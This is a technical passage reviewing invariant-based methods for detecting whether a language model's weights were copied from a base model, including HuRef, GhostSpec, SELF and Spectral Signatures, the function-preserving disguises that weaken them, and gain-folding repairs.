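The choice of tokens matters because a developer who adapts a model to a new language often adds tokens to its vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues run the model's tokenizer over a standard corpus, discard every token that never appears, and keep the 4,096 rarest of the rest. This removes most of the added tokens, because they don't occur in the corpus. Further training also changes the embeddings of rare tokens least.

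Each term is then a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix regardless of the model's width, so even models of different sizes can be compared. To allow for different depths, Zeng and colleagues use only the last two layers, which gives six matrices and about 100 million numbers. Their score is the cosine similarity between the two models' terms. *HuRef* reports it as a percentage, so 0.9135 appears as 91.35.

| Compared with LLaMA-7B | Origin | Raw cosine similarity | Invariant terms |
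|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Derived | 0.9991 | 0.9995 |
| Vicuna | Derived | 0.9980 | 0.9942 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Derived | 0.9968 | 0.9357 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | Derived | 0.9952 | 0.9135 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Independent | 0.0151 | 0.0316 |
| InternLM-7B | Independent | 0.0028 | 0.0003 |

These rows include the highest and lowest invariant scores among the ten derived and four independent models in the main comparison. BiLLa, another model with continued pretraining in a new language, appears in a longer list of descendants and scores 0.8256. Heavy retraining lowers the similarity of the invariant terms more than that of the raw weights, partly because each term multiplies four matrices and so accumulates the changes in all four. This doesn't fully explain the drop, since $0.9952^4$ is still 0.98. The embeddings and last layers of the Chinese models have probably changed more than their average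 weight.

Zeng and colleagues also collected 51 models derived from 18 different base models, and each scored highest against its true base. Their most informative control is a set of four small models that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. These scored between 0.021 and 0.024 against each other, so training models the same way doesn't produce a high score.

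Low scores between models with different tokenizers are weaker evidence, because the rows of their terms correspond to different tokens and there is little reason to expect them to match. A few scores in the comparison of 28 independent models are not low, although Zeng and colleagues describe the scores as consistently low and report an average of 0.0038. OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two Meta models of different widths, score 0.46. GPT-2 Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B score 0.18, and Falcon-7B and Falcon-180B score $-0.11$. These exceptions may arise because the embeddings of rare tokens, which training has barely changed, have a large common component. All entries of a term would then share an average value, and the cosine would partly compare those averages, as it did with the gains in the Korean dispute. The score of 0.46 is still well below that of any known descendant.

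None of these models had been disguised, so the scores measure tolerance of further training. The evidence for resistance to disguise comes from the algebra. For owners who want to keep the terms secret, *HuRef* also converts the terms into a picture of a dog. A zero-knowledge proof then shows, without revealing the weights, that the owner computed the picture correctly.

The same kind of product can also watermark a model. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, adjust some embedding entries to satisfy secret linear equations built from the first layer's embedding, query and key matrices.

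### Testing the claim of a complete list

*HuRef* lists three kinds of transformation as "all possible attacks": inserting invertible matrices inside attention, reordering neurons, and reordering the residual stream. The terms are invariant under all three, so if the list were complete, no transformation that exactly preserves the model's outputs could change them.

The list of transformations is incomplete even for the paper's simplified equations. It leaves out the common shift of the unembedding columns, which the final softmax cancels in untied models. That shift doesn't change the terms, because they don't contain the unembedding. For a real Llama model, the list also omits rotations, changes of gain and the scaling of neurons. How much each omission matters for detection depends on how the omitted transformation affects the terms.

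| Change missing from the list | $H_{QK}$ | $H_{VO}$ | $H_{FF}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector added to all unembedding columns | Same | Same | Same |
| Stream rotated, all gains already one | Same | Same | Same |
| Whole stream multiplied by $c$ | Times $c^2$ | Times $c^3$ | Times $c^3$ |
| Gains replaced, reading matrices adjusted | Different | Different | Different |
| Up and down weights rescaled neuron by neuron | Same | Same | Depends on the matrices used |

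Multiplying the stream by a positive $c$ does not affect the comparison if the investigator computes a separate cosine for each matrix, because a cosine ignores length. If the investigator instead joins all six matrices into one long vector, a very large or small $c$ would change how much each matrix contributes to the cosine and could lower the score. The transformations in the last two rows of the table are a more serious problem.

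### New gains

Zhu and colleagues found the problem with gains. One of the six transformations in their Appendix F is too broad because their formulas omit rotary encoding.

| Transformation in Appendix F | Exact for Llama? |
|---|---|
| Reorder the coordinates of the stream | Yes |
| Reorder the neurons of each layer | Yes |
| Rotate the stream | Yes, if the gains and reading matrices change to match |
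| Rotate queries and keys by any full-width orthogonal matrix | No, only within each rotary pair |
| Replace the gains by any nonzero numbers | Yes, if the reading matrices change to match |
| Multiply the up matrix by a constant and divide the down matrix by it | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues' disguised models kept their outputs, but a real Llama model could not have done so under random full-width query-key rotations. Their result against *HuRef* still holds because any query-key rotation cancels inside $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, so the rotations did not contribute to the change in *HuRef*'s terms.

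The terms change because they contain the reading matrices but not the gains. Write $D$ for the diagonal matrix of old gains and $D'$ for that of the new ones. After a rotation $Q$ and a change of gains, each reading matrix $W$ becomes $D'^{-1} Q^{\top} D\, W$. In the terms, this matrix comes after $E_0 Q$, which gives

$$(E_0 Q)(D'^{-1} Q^{\top} D\,W) = E_0\,L\,W, \qquad L = Q D'^{-1} Q^{\top} D.$$

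The three terms therefore become

$$E_0 L\, W_Q W_K^{\top} L^{\top} E_0^{\top}, \qquad E_0 L\, W_V W_O E_0^{\top}, \qquad E_0 L\, W_1 W_2 E_0^{\top},$$

with the feed-forward block using its own gains in $L$. (Zhu and colleagues print a second gain factor after the output and down matrices, which contradicts their own transformation rules. Their conclusion holds without it.) The factor $L$ disappears only if $D' = Q^{\top} D\, Q$, the condition that *AWM* derived for passing a rotation through RMSNorm. Signed permutations satisfy it, which is why the terms withstand reordering.

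A rotation isn't necessary. In the two-token example, let the gains be 2 and 1. The copier changes the first gain to $-2$ and compensates by reversing the sign of the first row of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The output is the same, but

$$H_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 1 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the cosine between the two is $-4/36 \approx -0.11$.

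Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-2-7B and two of its fine-tuned descendants, Vicuna and Nous-Hermes.

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | $H_{QK}$ | $H_{VO}$ | $H_{FF}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| Nous-Hermes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-2-7B, disguised | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| Vicuna, disguised | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Nous-Hermes, disguised | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.106 |
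| LLaMA-7B, independent | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| AmberChat, independent | 0.129 | $-0.009$ | 0.020 |
| OpenLLaMA, independent | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The query-key term no longer separates copies from independent models at all. In the other two columns, every disguised copy still scores above every independent model, but the margin is small and there are only three models of each kind.

A rough calculation accounts for this pattern. Assume that the entries of the weight products are unrelated to each other, that the embeddings favour no direction and that $Q$ is random. The cosine for $H_{VO}$ and $H_{FF}$ then falls to about

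$$r = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(g)}{\mathrm{RMS}(g)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{mean}(1/g')}{\mathrm{RMS}(1/g')},$$

and the cosine for $H_{QK}$, which contains $L$ twice, falls to about $r^2$. New gains drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would typically make $r$ about 0.08, close to the measured values for the value-output and feed-forward terms. The estimate for the query-key term would be below 0.01, and nothing of that size would show against the roughly 0.1 that independent models score there.

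By the same estimate, less extreme gains lower the score much less. If both the old gains and the reciprocals of the new ones vary by 30% around their average, $r$ is 0.92 and $r^2$ is 0.84, far above the level of unrelated models. Real weights are less uniform than the calculation assumes, and a few dominant coordinates could change the result substantially. Still, a copier who wants a score as low as Zhu and colleagues' probably has to install gains that look strange.

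### Putting the gains back

The repair is to fold each gain into the matrix that reads it before forming the products:

$$E_0 D_a W_Q W_K^{\top} D_a E_0^{\top}, \qquad E_0 D_a W_V W_O E_0^{\top}, \qquad E_0 D_f W_1 W_2 E_0^{\top},$$

where $D_a$ and $D_f$ hold the gains before attention and before the feed-forward block. In a disguised copy, each embedding and reading matrix now meet as

$$(E_0 Q)\,D'\,(D'^{-1} Q^{\top} D\, W) = E_0 D\, W.$$

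The new gains cancel first, then the rotation cancels, so the copy's terms are exactly the same as the original's. In the two-token example, the original gains of 2 and 1 and the disguised gains of $-2$ and 1 both give a folded query-key term with rows $(4, 12)$ and $(4, 16)$.

This proves invariance in exact arithmetic, but it doesn't show how much the folded terms drift or how unrelated models score. Zeng and colleagues did not test the folded terms, and neither did Zhu and colleagues, who moved on to a method that aligns the two models' neurons. Guo and colleagues also multiply the raw matrices in their watermark. The folded terms may drift little, since the gains of INTELLECT-3 stayed almost identical to those of GLM through fine-tuning. But if a few coordinates have very large gains, they could dominate the folded terms and raise the scores of unrelated models. Anyone using the terms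 as evidence would have to measure this first.

Folding also matters for methods based on singular values. A change of gains multiplies $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ by $L$ on both sides, and $L$ is generally not orthogonal, so the singular values change.

Other normalizations need their own adjustments. In a model that normalizes a block's output, the copier can flip the sign of a column of $W_O$ together with the gain that follows. Flipping half the columns would bring the similarity of the raw value-output term close to zero, so the product must also include that gain, after $W_O$. With query-key normalization, the copier can multiply one head's query weights by a million without changing the output. That head would then dominate the sum over heads in $H_{QK}$, so the investigator would have to compare heads one at a time, with the query and key gains between the query and key matrices.

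### The feed-forward term in a gated block

The product $W_1 W_2$ is an invariant, although even a plain feed-forward block doesn't compute it. The block applies an activation between the two matrices, and it would compute $W_1 W_2$ if that activation left every number unchanged.

A gated block has three matrices, and *HuRef* doesn't say which two it multiplies. Zhu and colleagues infer from the experiments that they are the gate and down matrices. With $g_j$ for neuron $j$'s gate column, $u_j$ for its up column and $d_j$ for its down row, the product is

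$$W_{\text{gate}} W_{\text{down}} = \sum_j g_j\, d_j.$$

The sum $\sum_j g_j d_j$ is not invariant, because the up-down scaling replaces $d_j$ by $d_j / c_j$ and leaves $g_j$ unchanged. For example, if two neurons have gate columns $(1, 0)^{\top}$ and $(0, 1)^{\top}$ and down rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the product of the gate and down matrices is the identity matrix. Flipping the signs of the second neuron's up column and down row doesn't change the function the block computes, but the product becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and $-1$. The cosine between the two products is 0.

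In a full-size model, flipping the signs of a random half of the neurons should have much the same effect, as long as the neurons contribute about equally and their contributions are unrelated. The flips cause no rounding and leave the gains and all column lengths unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' version of the scaling uses one constant for a whole layer, which only multiplies the term by a number, so a positive constant doesn't change the cosine and a negative one reverses its sign.

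The product of the up and down matrices doesn't have this weakness, because the factors $c_j$ and $1/c_j$ cancel inside $\sum_j u_j d_j$. The gate can go with itself. The copier can reorder the gate columns but not rescale them, so $W_{\text{gate}} W_{\text{gate}}^{\top}$ is also invariant under the neuron symmetries. Between embeddings and folded gains, the two terms for a Llama-type block are

$$E_0 D_f W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}} E_0^{\top}, \qquad E_0 D_f W_{\text{gate}} W_{\text{gate}}^{\top} D_f E_0^{\top}.$$

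The gate term needs a careful baseline because two unrelated models can have a cosine similarity well above zero. The term is a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, so its diagonal entries are never negative.

Neither term records which gate belongs to which up column and down row. A third kind of product does. For a single token with embedding $e$, compute

$$E_0 D_f W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{diag}(e D_f W_{\text{gate}})\,W_{\text{down}} E_0^{\top}.$$

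The diagonal matrix in the middle weights each neuron by its gate value for that token. Reordering the neurons reorders these weights too, and the scaling factors cancel as before because diagonal matrices commute. This product is also closer to what the block does. SiLU$(z)$ is roughly $z/2$ for small $z$, so when the gate values are small, a neuron's contribution is roughly half its gate value times its up value times its down row. However, each gate token the investigator tries requires a separate matrix.

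In a mixture-of-experts model, the sum of the up-down products of all the experts in a layer doesn't depend on how the copier numbers the experts.

### One set of products per coordinate pair

With rotary encoding, someone who copies a model can insert far fewer matrices between the queries and keys without changing the model's output. More quantities therefore stay fixed, and an investigator can compare more than one product of weight matrices.

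Tran and colleagues write the rotary matrix as a sum over coordinate pairs. For pair $p$, which turns at rate $\theta_p$, the 2 by 2 block at offset $\tau$ is

$$\cos(\tau\theta_p)\,I + \sin(\tau\theta_p)\,S,$$

where $S$ is the quarter turn from the introduction. This suggests separating the pairs. Let $W_Q^{(i,p)}$ be the two columns of query head $i$ that belong to pair $p$, and let $W_K^{(c(i),p)}$ be the matching columns of the key head it uses. For each pair, define

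$$\begin{aligned}
F_p &= \sum_i E_0 D_a\, W_Q^{(i,p)}\, W_K^{(c(i),p)\top} D_a E_0^{\top}, \\
G_p &= \sum_i E_0 D_a\, W_Q^{(i,p)}\, S\, W_K^{(c(i),p)\top} D_a E_0^{\top}.
\end{aligned}$$

The copier can multiply the query columns of a pair by a scaled rotation $M$ and the key columns by $M^{-\top}$. In $F_p$ these two factors cancel. In $G_p$ they leave $M S M^{-1}$ in the middle, which equals $S$ because scaled rotations of the plane commute. Both $F_p$ and $G_p$ are therefore invariant, and summing each over heads makes it independent of head numbering. Each pair has its own rate, so pairs don't need to be matched between models with the same rotary settings. If several pairs shared a rate, the investigator would have to sum over those pairs too.

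A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 64 pairs and so 128 of these matrices. The folded version of $H_{QK}$ is the sum of the 64 matrices $F_p$, which corresponds to offset zero, and includes nothing from the $G_p$.

In the earlier example with query $(1, 0)$ and key $(1, 1)$, $F = 1$ and $G = -1$ if we leave out the embeddings. The permitted change $M = 2Q$ leaves both values the same. The matrix $C$, which rotary encoding does not permit, leaves $F = 1$ but changes $G$ to $-2$. $G$ therefore distinguishes the altered model from the original, which the sum $F$ alone cannot do.

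The finer products help separate models that compute different functions. They resist disguise no better than the folded $H_{QK}$, since both are exactly invariant under the permitted changes. At 4,096 tokens, 128 matrices would hold over two billion numbers per layer, but using a hundred tokens would reduce this to 1.28 million. An investigator could also keep the heads separate, which would give 4,096 matrices per layer, but would then have to match heads between the two models. The invariance of $F_p$ and $G_p$ follows from their definitions, but their tolerance of fine-tuning has not yet been measured on real models.

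## How much information an invariant keeps

The products $F_p$ and $G_p$ can distinguish models that the single product $H_{QK}$ cannot, even though all of these products are invariant. Invariance alone is a weak requirement, because a function that returns zero for every model is also invariant but cannot distinguish any of them.

An invariant $I$ is *complete* for a group $G$ of symmetries if

$$I(\theta) = I(\theta') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \theta' = g\cdot\theta \ \text{ for some } g \in G.$$

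Every invariant takes the same value on all models in the same orbit. A complete invariant also takes different values on different orbits, so two models with the same value must be related by a symmetry. Mathematicians also call such invariants *separating*.

### A value-output product loses nothing

An attention head has a $d \times k$ value matrix $W_V$ and a $k \times d$ output matrix $W_O$. Replacing them with $W_V N$ and $N^{-1} W_O$, for any invertible matrix $N$, leaves the product $W_V W_O$ unchanged. If both matrices have full rank $k$, every head with the same product can be obtained this way.

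To prove this, suppose that $W_V W_O = W_V' W_O'$. The $k$ rows of $W_O'$ are independent, so there is a matrix $R$ with $W_O' R = I$. Multiplying both sides by $R$ gives

$$W_V' = W_V\,(W_O R) = W_V N, \qquad N = W_O R.$$

The $k \times k$ matrix $N$ must be invertible, because otherwise $W_V N$ would have a lower rank than $W_V'$. Substituting $W_V N$ for $W_V'$ in the original equation gives $W_V W_O = W_V N W_O'$. The columns of $W_V$ are independent, so we can cancel $W_V$ on the left to get $W_O = N W_O'$, or $W_O' = N^{-1} W_O$, as claimed.

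For a head of width 128 in a model of width 4,096, the two matrices contain 1,048,576 numbers. The choice of $N$ accounts for 16,384 of them. That leaves 1,032,192, which is the number of degrees of freedom of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 128, so the product keeps everything that can affect the output.

The same algebra appears in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters by adding a product $UV^{\top}$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) train neural networks that take these updates as input. They prove that if $U$ and $V$ have full rank, a network given the product $UV^{\top}$ can approximate any continuous function of $U$ and $V$ that doesn't change when an invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between $U$ and $V^{\top}$.

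### Complete invariants for neurons and rotations

The unordered collection of neurons is a complete invariant under neuron reordering, provided each neuron's weights are kept together. In a Llama-type block, neuron $j$ is the triple $(g_j, u_j, d_j)$ of gate column, up column and down row. Separate collections of gate columns, up columns and down rows are also invariant, but they are not complete because they don't record which gate column is paired with which up column.

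Replacing $u_j$ and $d_j$ by the matrix $u_j d_j$ cancels the scale factor from the up-down scaling. By the proof above with $k = 1$, this loses no other information if neither vector is zero, so the unordered collection of pairs $(g_j,\, u_j d_j)$ is complete for reordering and scaling together.

Summing the matrices $u_j d_j$ gives the product $W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$, but the sum loses much more information. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the up and down matrices contain 117 million numbers and their product contains 17 million. The proof doesn't apply to this layer because the inner dimension, 14,336, is larger than the width. Even where the proof does apply, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between up and down leaves the product unchanged, and most such changes would ruin the block's output.

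Inner products are a complete invariant for rotations. *Scalars are universal* (2021) restates the classical theorem from invariant theory that if a function of several vectors doesn't change when they all rotate together, it depends only on their inner products. *Machine learning and invariant theory* (2022) gives the version for polynomials. *Generalized Reduction to the Isotropy for Flexible Equivariant Neural Fields* (2026) uses squared lengths and distances, which contain the same information, and adds determinants when reflections are excluded. Inner products are the right choice here because a copier can use reflections.

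If the vectors are the rows of an invertible matrix $B$, the proof is one line. Suppose that $BB^{\top} = B'B'^{\top}$ and let $Q = B^{-1}B'$. Then

$$QQ^{\top} = B^{-1}B'B'^{\top}B^{-\top} = B^{-1}BB^{\top}B^{-\top} = I,$$

so $B' = BQ$ with $Q$ orthogonal.

In a transformer, after gain folding, the vectors are the rows of the embedding and of the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the columns of the matrices that read from it. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,960,448 of these vectors. Their inner products with the embeddings of 4,096 tokens, chosen so that those embeddings are linearly independent, determine all of the roughly two trillion pairwise inner products. That is still 8.03 billion numbers, as many as the model has weights, excluding its gains.

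*HuRef*'s terms come close to this for attention. With 4,096 independent embeddings in $E_0$, the folded value-output term and the inner products $E_0E_0^{\top}$ together determine $D_a W_V W_O$ up to a rotation that is the same for every layer. Without $E_0E_0^{\top}$, any invertible matrix could take the place of the rotation.

### Summing over heads

In a layer with many heads, $W_V W_O$ is the sum of the heads' separate products, and the sum doesn't show what each head contributed. Suppose every query head has its own key and value head, and we exchange the value and output matrices of two heads but leave their queries and keys in place. Each head then attends to the same tokens as before but copies different information from them, so the layer generally computes a different function. The sum of the query-key products and the sum of the value-output products both stay the same.

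With 32 heads of width 128, the transformations between values and outputs that preserve the function have $32 \times 128^2 = 524{,}288$ free parameters. The sum stays the same under any invertible 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 32 times as many free parameters, so it also stays the same under many transformations that change the function.

An investigator can avoid this loss by pairing each head's query-key product with its value-output product and leaving the pairs unordered. By the theorems of Tran and colleagues, this collection is complete for almost all attention layers without rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, each head needs the two products for every coordinate pair instead of the single query-key product. But because the collection is unordered, anyone comparing two models has to match their heads.

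### What singular values leave out

Singular values contain nothing about the directions in which a matrix stretches space. Compare a diagonal matrix with the same matrix followed by the quarter turn $S$ from the introduction:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AS = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have singular values 3 and 1. But $A$ sends $(1, 0)$ to $(3, 0)$, and $AS$ sends it to $(0, -3)$.

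Putterman and colleagues measured the practical effect of this loss. They fine-tuned 2,046 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on different subsets of ten image classes, then trained networks to predict from each copy's LoRA update which classes it had been fine-tuned on. Accuracy was 88.9% with the full products, 65.6% with only the singular values, and 49.6% with the raw factors, which is no better than guessing. However, singular values were much better for predicting *how many* classes had been used, with 73.1% accuracy against 31.6% for the full products. Apparently, the amount of training data affected the sizes of the changes, and the content of the data affected their directions.

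The singular vectors, the perpendicular directions that go with the singular values, hold the missing information. *W2T* (2026), another method for LoRA updates, keeps both the values and the vectors, which is enough to rebuild the product. LoRA updates to the same base model share its coordinates, so their singular vectors can be compared. In a disguised model, the singular vectors rotate with the residual stream, so methods for detecting copies drop them.

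Singular values alone discard more information than is necessary for invariance to a rotation of the residual stream. A copier who rotates the stream has to use the same $Q$ everywhere, so a value-output product $A$ (with the gains folded in) becomes $Q^{\top} A\, Q$. Singular values also stay the same under $Q_1 A\, Q_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are unrelated rotations, even though this change would generally break the model.

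The shared rotation also preserves relations between layers. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the products of two layers, $A_1 A_2$ becomes

$$(Q^{\top} A_1 Q)(Q^{\top} A_2 Q) = Q^{\top} A_1 A_2\, Q,$$

and its singular values don't change either. Suppose that in one model both layers have the product $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, and in another the second layer has $\mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$ instead. Every layer in both models has singular values 3 and 1, so separate lists for each layer are identical. But $A_1 A_2$ has singular values 9 and 1 in one model and 3 and 3 in the other, so no rotation turns one into the other. GhostSpec, *SELF* and *Spectral Signatures*, the three spectral methods described next, all compute separate numbers for each layer and use no such products.

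### GhostSpec

GhostSpec, the method of Wang and colleagues, compares two models in the following steps:

1. In every layer of each model, form $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $W_V W_O$ and compute their largest singular values.
2. For each pair of layers, one from each model, decide how many singular values to compare. The number is the smaller of the two lists' *effective ranks*. If $p_j$ is the share of the $j$-th singular value in the total, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j)$. It is $n$ for $n$ equal values and about 1.75 for the values 3 and 1.
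3. Rescale each shortened list so that its largest value is 1 and its smallest is 0, then take the mean squared difference between the lists. Average the results for the two products.
4. Match each layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, keeping the layers in order. Dynamic programming finds the cheapest matching, with a penalty of 0.002 for each layer skipped.
5. Average the distances between the matched layers and convert the result $\delta$ into a similarity score,

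$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1000(\delta - 0.00371)}}.$$

By this formula, a model compared with itself scores 0.976, not 1. Wang and colleagues count two models as related if they score above 0.85, which corresponds to a mean squared difference of about 0.002. A lighter version of the method averages each rescaled list to one number per layer and compares how that number changes across layers.

GhostSpec must form the products before taking singular values. When Wang and colleagues instead took the singular values of the four attention matrices separately, a disguised copy of Llama-2's chat model scored only 0.26. The products cancel any matrix inserted inside a head, the singular values then remove the rotation of the stream, and the rescaling in step 3 removes a common factor. Changes to the feed-forward weights have no effect, because GhostSpec doesn't use them.

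New gains affect the singular values. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1 and $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the identity, whose singular values are both 1. If a copier folds the gains into the weights and sets them to one, the product becomes $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, with singular values 4 and 1, although the model computes the same function. As with *HuRef*'s terms, the fix is to use the folded products, here $D_a W_Q W_K^{\top} D_a$ and $D_a W_V W_O$. New gains don't change these products, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change their singular values.

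### SELF

*SELF* uses only the query and key matrices of the first eight layers. From each layer, it takes the 256 largest singular values of $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and the 256 largest eigenvalues, by magnitude, of $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. An eigenvalue is a number, possibly complex, by which a matrix scales some vector. *SELF* divides each list by its length as a vector, and the 16 lists together contain 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers, and *SELF* counts one model as derived from the other if the distance is below 24. In grouped-query attention, it repeats each shared key matrix for every query head that uses it.

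After a rotation $Q$ of the stream and an inserted matrix $M$, the second product becomes

$$(Q^{\top} W_Q M)^{\top}(Q^{\top} W_K M^{-\top}) = M^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,M^{-\top}.$$

This is the same matrix in another basis, so its eigenvalues don't change. *SELF* proves this for reorderings of the stream, but the calculation works for every rotation.

$W_Q^{\top} W_K$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, by a standard theorem of linear algebra. *SELF* therefore computes both the singular values and the eigenvalues of a single matrix. The eigenvalues keep some of the information about directions that the singular values lose. For example, $A$ and $AS$ above have the same singular values, but $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and $AS$ has two imaginary eigenvalues of magnitude $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Eigenvalues are unchanged by a single shared rotation but can change under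 two unrelated rotations.

Eigenvalues are less reliable than singular values under further training, at least in theory. By Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix $\Delta$ to another matrix changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of $\Delta$. Eigenvalues have no such general guarantee. For a small $\Delta$, the bound on an eigenvalue's change is multiplied by an extra factor. In the first eight layers of Llama-2-7B, this factor averaged between 21 and 35 per layer and reached 931 for one eigenvalue.

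In practice, both lists moved far less than these bounds allow. *SELF* compared Llama-2-7B with CodeLlama-7B, a descendant with extensive further training on code. In the first layer, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ had changed by a matrix whose largest singular value was 309. Before rescaling, the 256 singular values had moved by about 2 on average and the eigenvalues by about 1. The choice of layers also affected the comparison, and with the last eight layers, some unrelated models came out closer than some related ones.

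*SELF* has the same weakness as GhostSpec when a copier replaces the gains. Folding the gains into the weights fixes both the singular values, which then come from $D_a W_Q W_K^{\top} D_a$, and the eigenvalues, which come from $W_Q^{\top} D_a^2 W_K$.

### Spectral Signatures

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, reduce each matrix to a single number and form no products at all. They take the seven matrices of a layer one at a time and compute the eigenvalues of $W^{\top} W$, which are the squared singular values. They then estimate how quickly the larger half of these values thins out towards the top, by fitting a power law. With $n$ eigenvalues in increasing order and $k = n/2$, the exponent is

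$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1} / \lambda_{n-k}\right)}.$$

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sum is $\ln 4 + \ln 2 \approx 2.08$, and $\alpha \approx 1.96$. A model with 32 layers and seven types of matrix in each layer has $7 \times 32 = 224$ exponents. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues take one type of matrix, rank the layers of each model by their exponents and compute the correlation between the two rankings. The similarity score is the average of the seven correlations, one for each type. For models of different depths, they first match the layers by dynamic programming, and for mixture-of-experts models they average over the experts.

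Only the rankings affect this score. There are $32!$ ways to rank 32 layers, so seven rankings contain at most about 824 bits, or 103 bytes, compared with about 16 billion bytes in a Llama-3.1-8B file.

The exponent depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying a matrix by a number or by orthogonal matrices on either side leaves it unchanged. Reordering neurons, renumbering heads and rotating the stream between models whose gains are all one therefore don't affect it. Other invertible matrices, such as a general $N$ between value and output, can change the exponent because it is computed from a single matrix, not from a product in which they could cancel. Scaling the neurons' up columns by widely different factors spreads out the singular values of $W_{\text{up}}$ and tends to lower its exponent.

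Zhang and colleagues describe their signature as invariant to common symmetries, and it scored perfectly in their test on disguised models. But the only disguises they tested were reordering neurons and multiplying matrices by a single number, and the algebra already guarantees invariance to both. Folding the normalization gains into the matrices that read from the residual stream would make the signature invariant to changes in the gains, but not to scaling neurons separately or inserting a general invertible matrix between the value and output projections.

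This table shows which changes to a Llama-type model leave each method's numbers exactly the same, apart from rounding. A "yes" includes cases where the method doesn't use the affected weights.

| Change that preserves the function | GhostSpec | *SELF* | *Spectral Signatures* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads renumbered or neurons reordered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stream rotated, all gains already one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
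| Query and key pairs rotated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Query and key pairs scaled by different factors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any invertible matrix between value and output | Yes | Yes | Only rotations, with one common scale |
| Up and down weights scaled neuron by neuron | Yes | Yes | Only sign flips or one common factor |
| Gains replaced, reading matrices adjusted | No | No | No |
| The same, if the investigator folds the gains first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

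With query-key normalization, a copier can also rescale the queries of a single head, which changes the numbers in all three methods.

### Coarse invariants and unrelated models

If one invariant can be computed from another, it stays the same under every change that preserves the other, and often under more changes. Flipping the signs of some gains, with matching flips in the reading matrices, lowers the similarity of *HuRef*'s unfolded terms but doesn't change the singular values of $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $W_V W_O$, because sign flips are orthogonal. Short lists of singular values can also be compared across models with different widths and vocabularies, whereas *HuRef*'s terms need tokens that both models share.

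A coarser invariant makes more unrelated models look alike, because it can never separate two models that a finer one does not. For example, two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with independent, normally distributed entries have a cosine similarity near zero. Yet their singular values are almost the same, because the distribution of these values depends only on the matrices' shape and the scale of the entries. Two models with different random seeds would therefore have nearly identical lists of singular values before training.

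Any difference between their spectra has to come from training. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's exponents start out nearly uniform, change a great deal in the first 16,000 training steps and then keep their pattern. The exponents are therefore stable under fine-tuning, but they reflect how a model was trained more than its random initialization. Two models trained in the same way from different seeds count as independent, but their spectra could still be similar. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92 with the spectral signature. The lowest score for a fine-tuned descendant of Llama-2-7B in the same comparison was 0.97.

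## Aligning two models before comparing them

An invariant leaves out everything a copier could have changed. With alignment, the investigator instead estimates the transformation between the two models, undoes it, and compares the weights directly. This keeps the details that products and singular values lose, and the estimated transformation can also show which layers or neurons a copier reused. But estimating the transformation means fitting one model to the other, and a flexible fit can make unrelated models look alike.

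### Two solvers

For reorderings, the standard tool is *linear assignment*. Let $C_{ij}$ measure how similar item $i$ of one model is to item $j$ of the other. The task is to find the permutation $\pi$ that maximizes $\sum_i C_{i,\pi(i)}$. Here is a table for two neurons:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Taking the largest entry first pairs neuron 1 with neuron 1, which leaves 0.1 for the second pair and a total of 1.0. The opposite pairing gives $0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5$. A full layer has too many permutations ($n!$) to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time proportional to $n^3$.

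Owners can also use assignment on their own models. In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, Luan, Wei and colleagues hide an identifier in the order of a model's heads, neurons and stream coordinates. Llama-3.2-1B has room for up to 33 such reorderings. The owner later reads the identifier by using assignment to match the model to the original weights.

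For rotations, the tool is *orthogonal Procrustes*. Given two matrices $A$ and $B$ of the same shape, it finds the orthogonal $Q$ that minimizes the sum of squared entries of $AQ - B$. One singular value decomposition gives the answer:

$$A^{\top}B = L\,\Sigma\,M^{\top} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = L M^{\top}.$$

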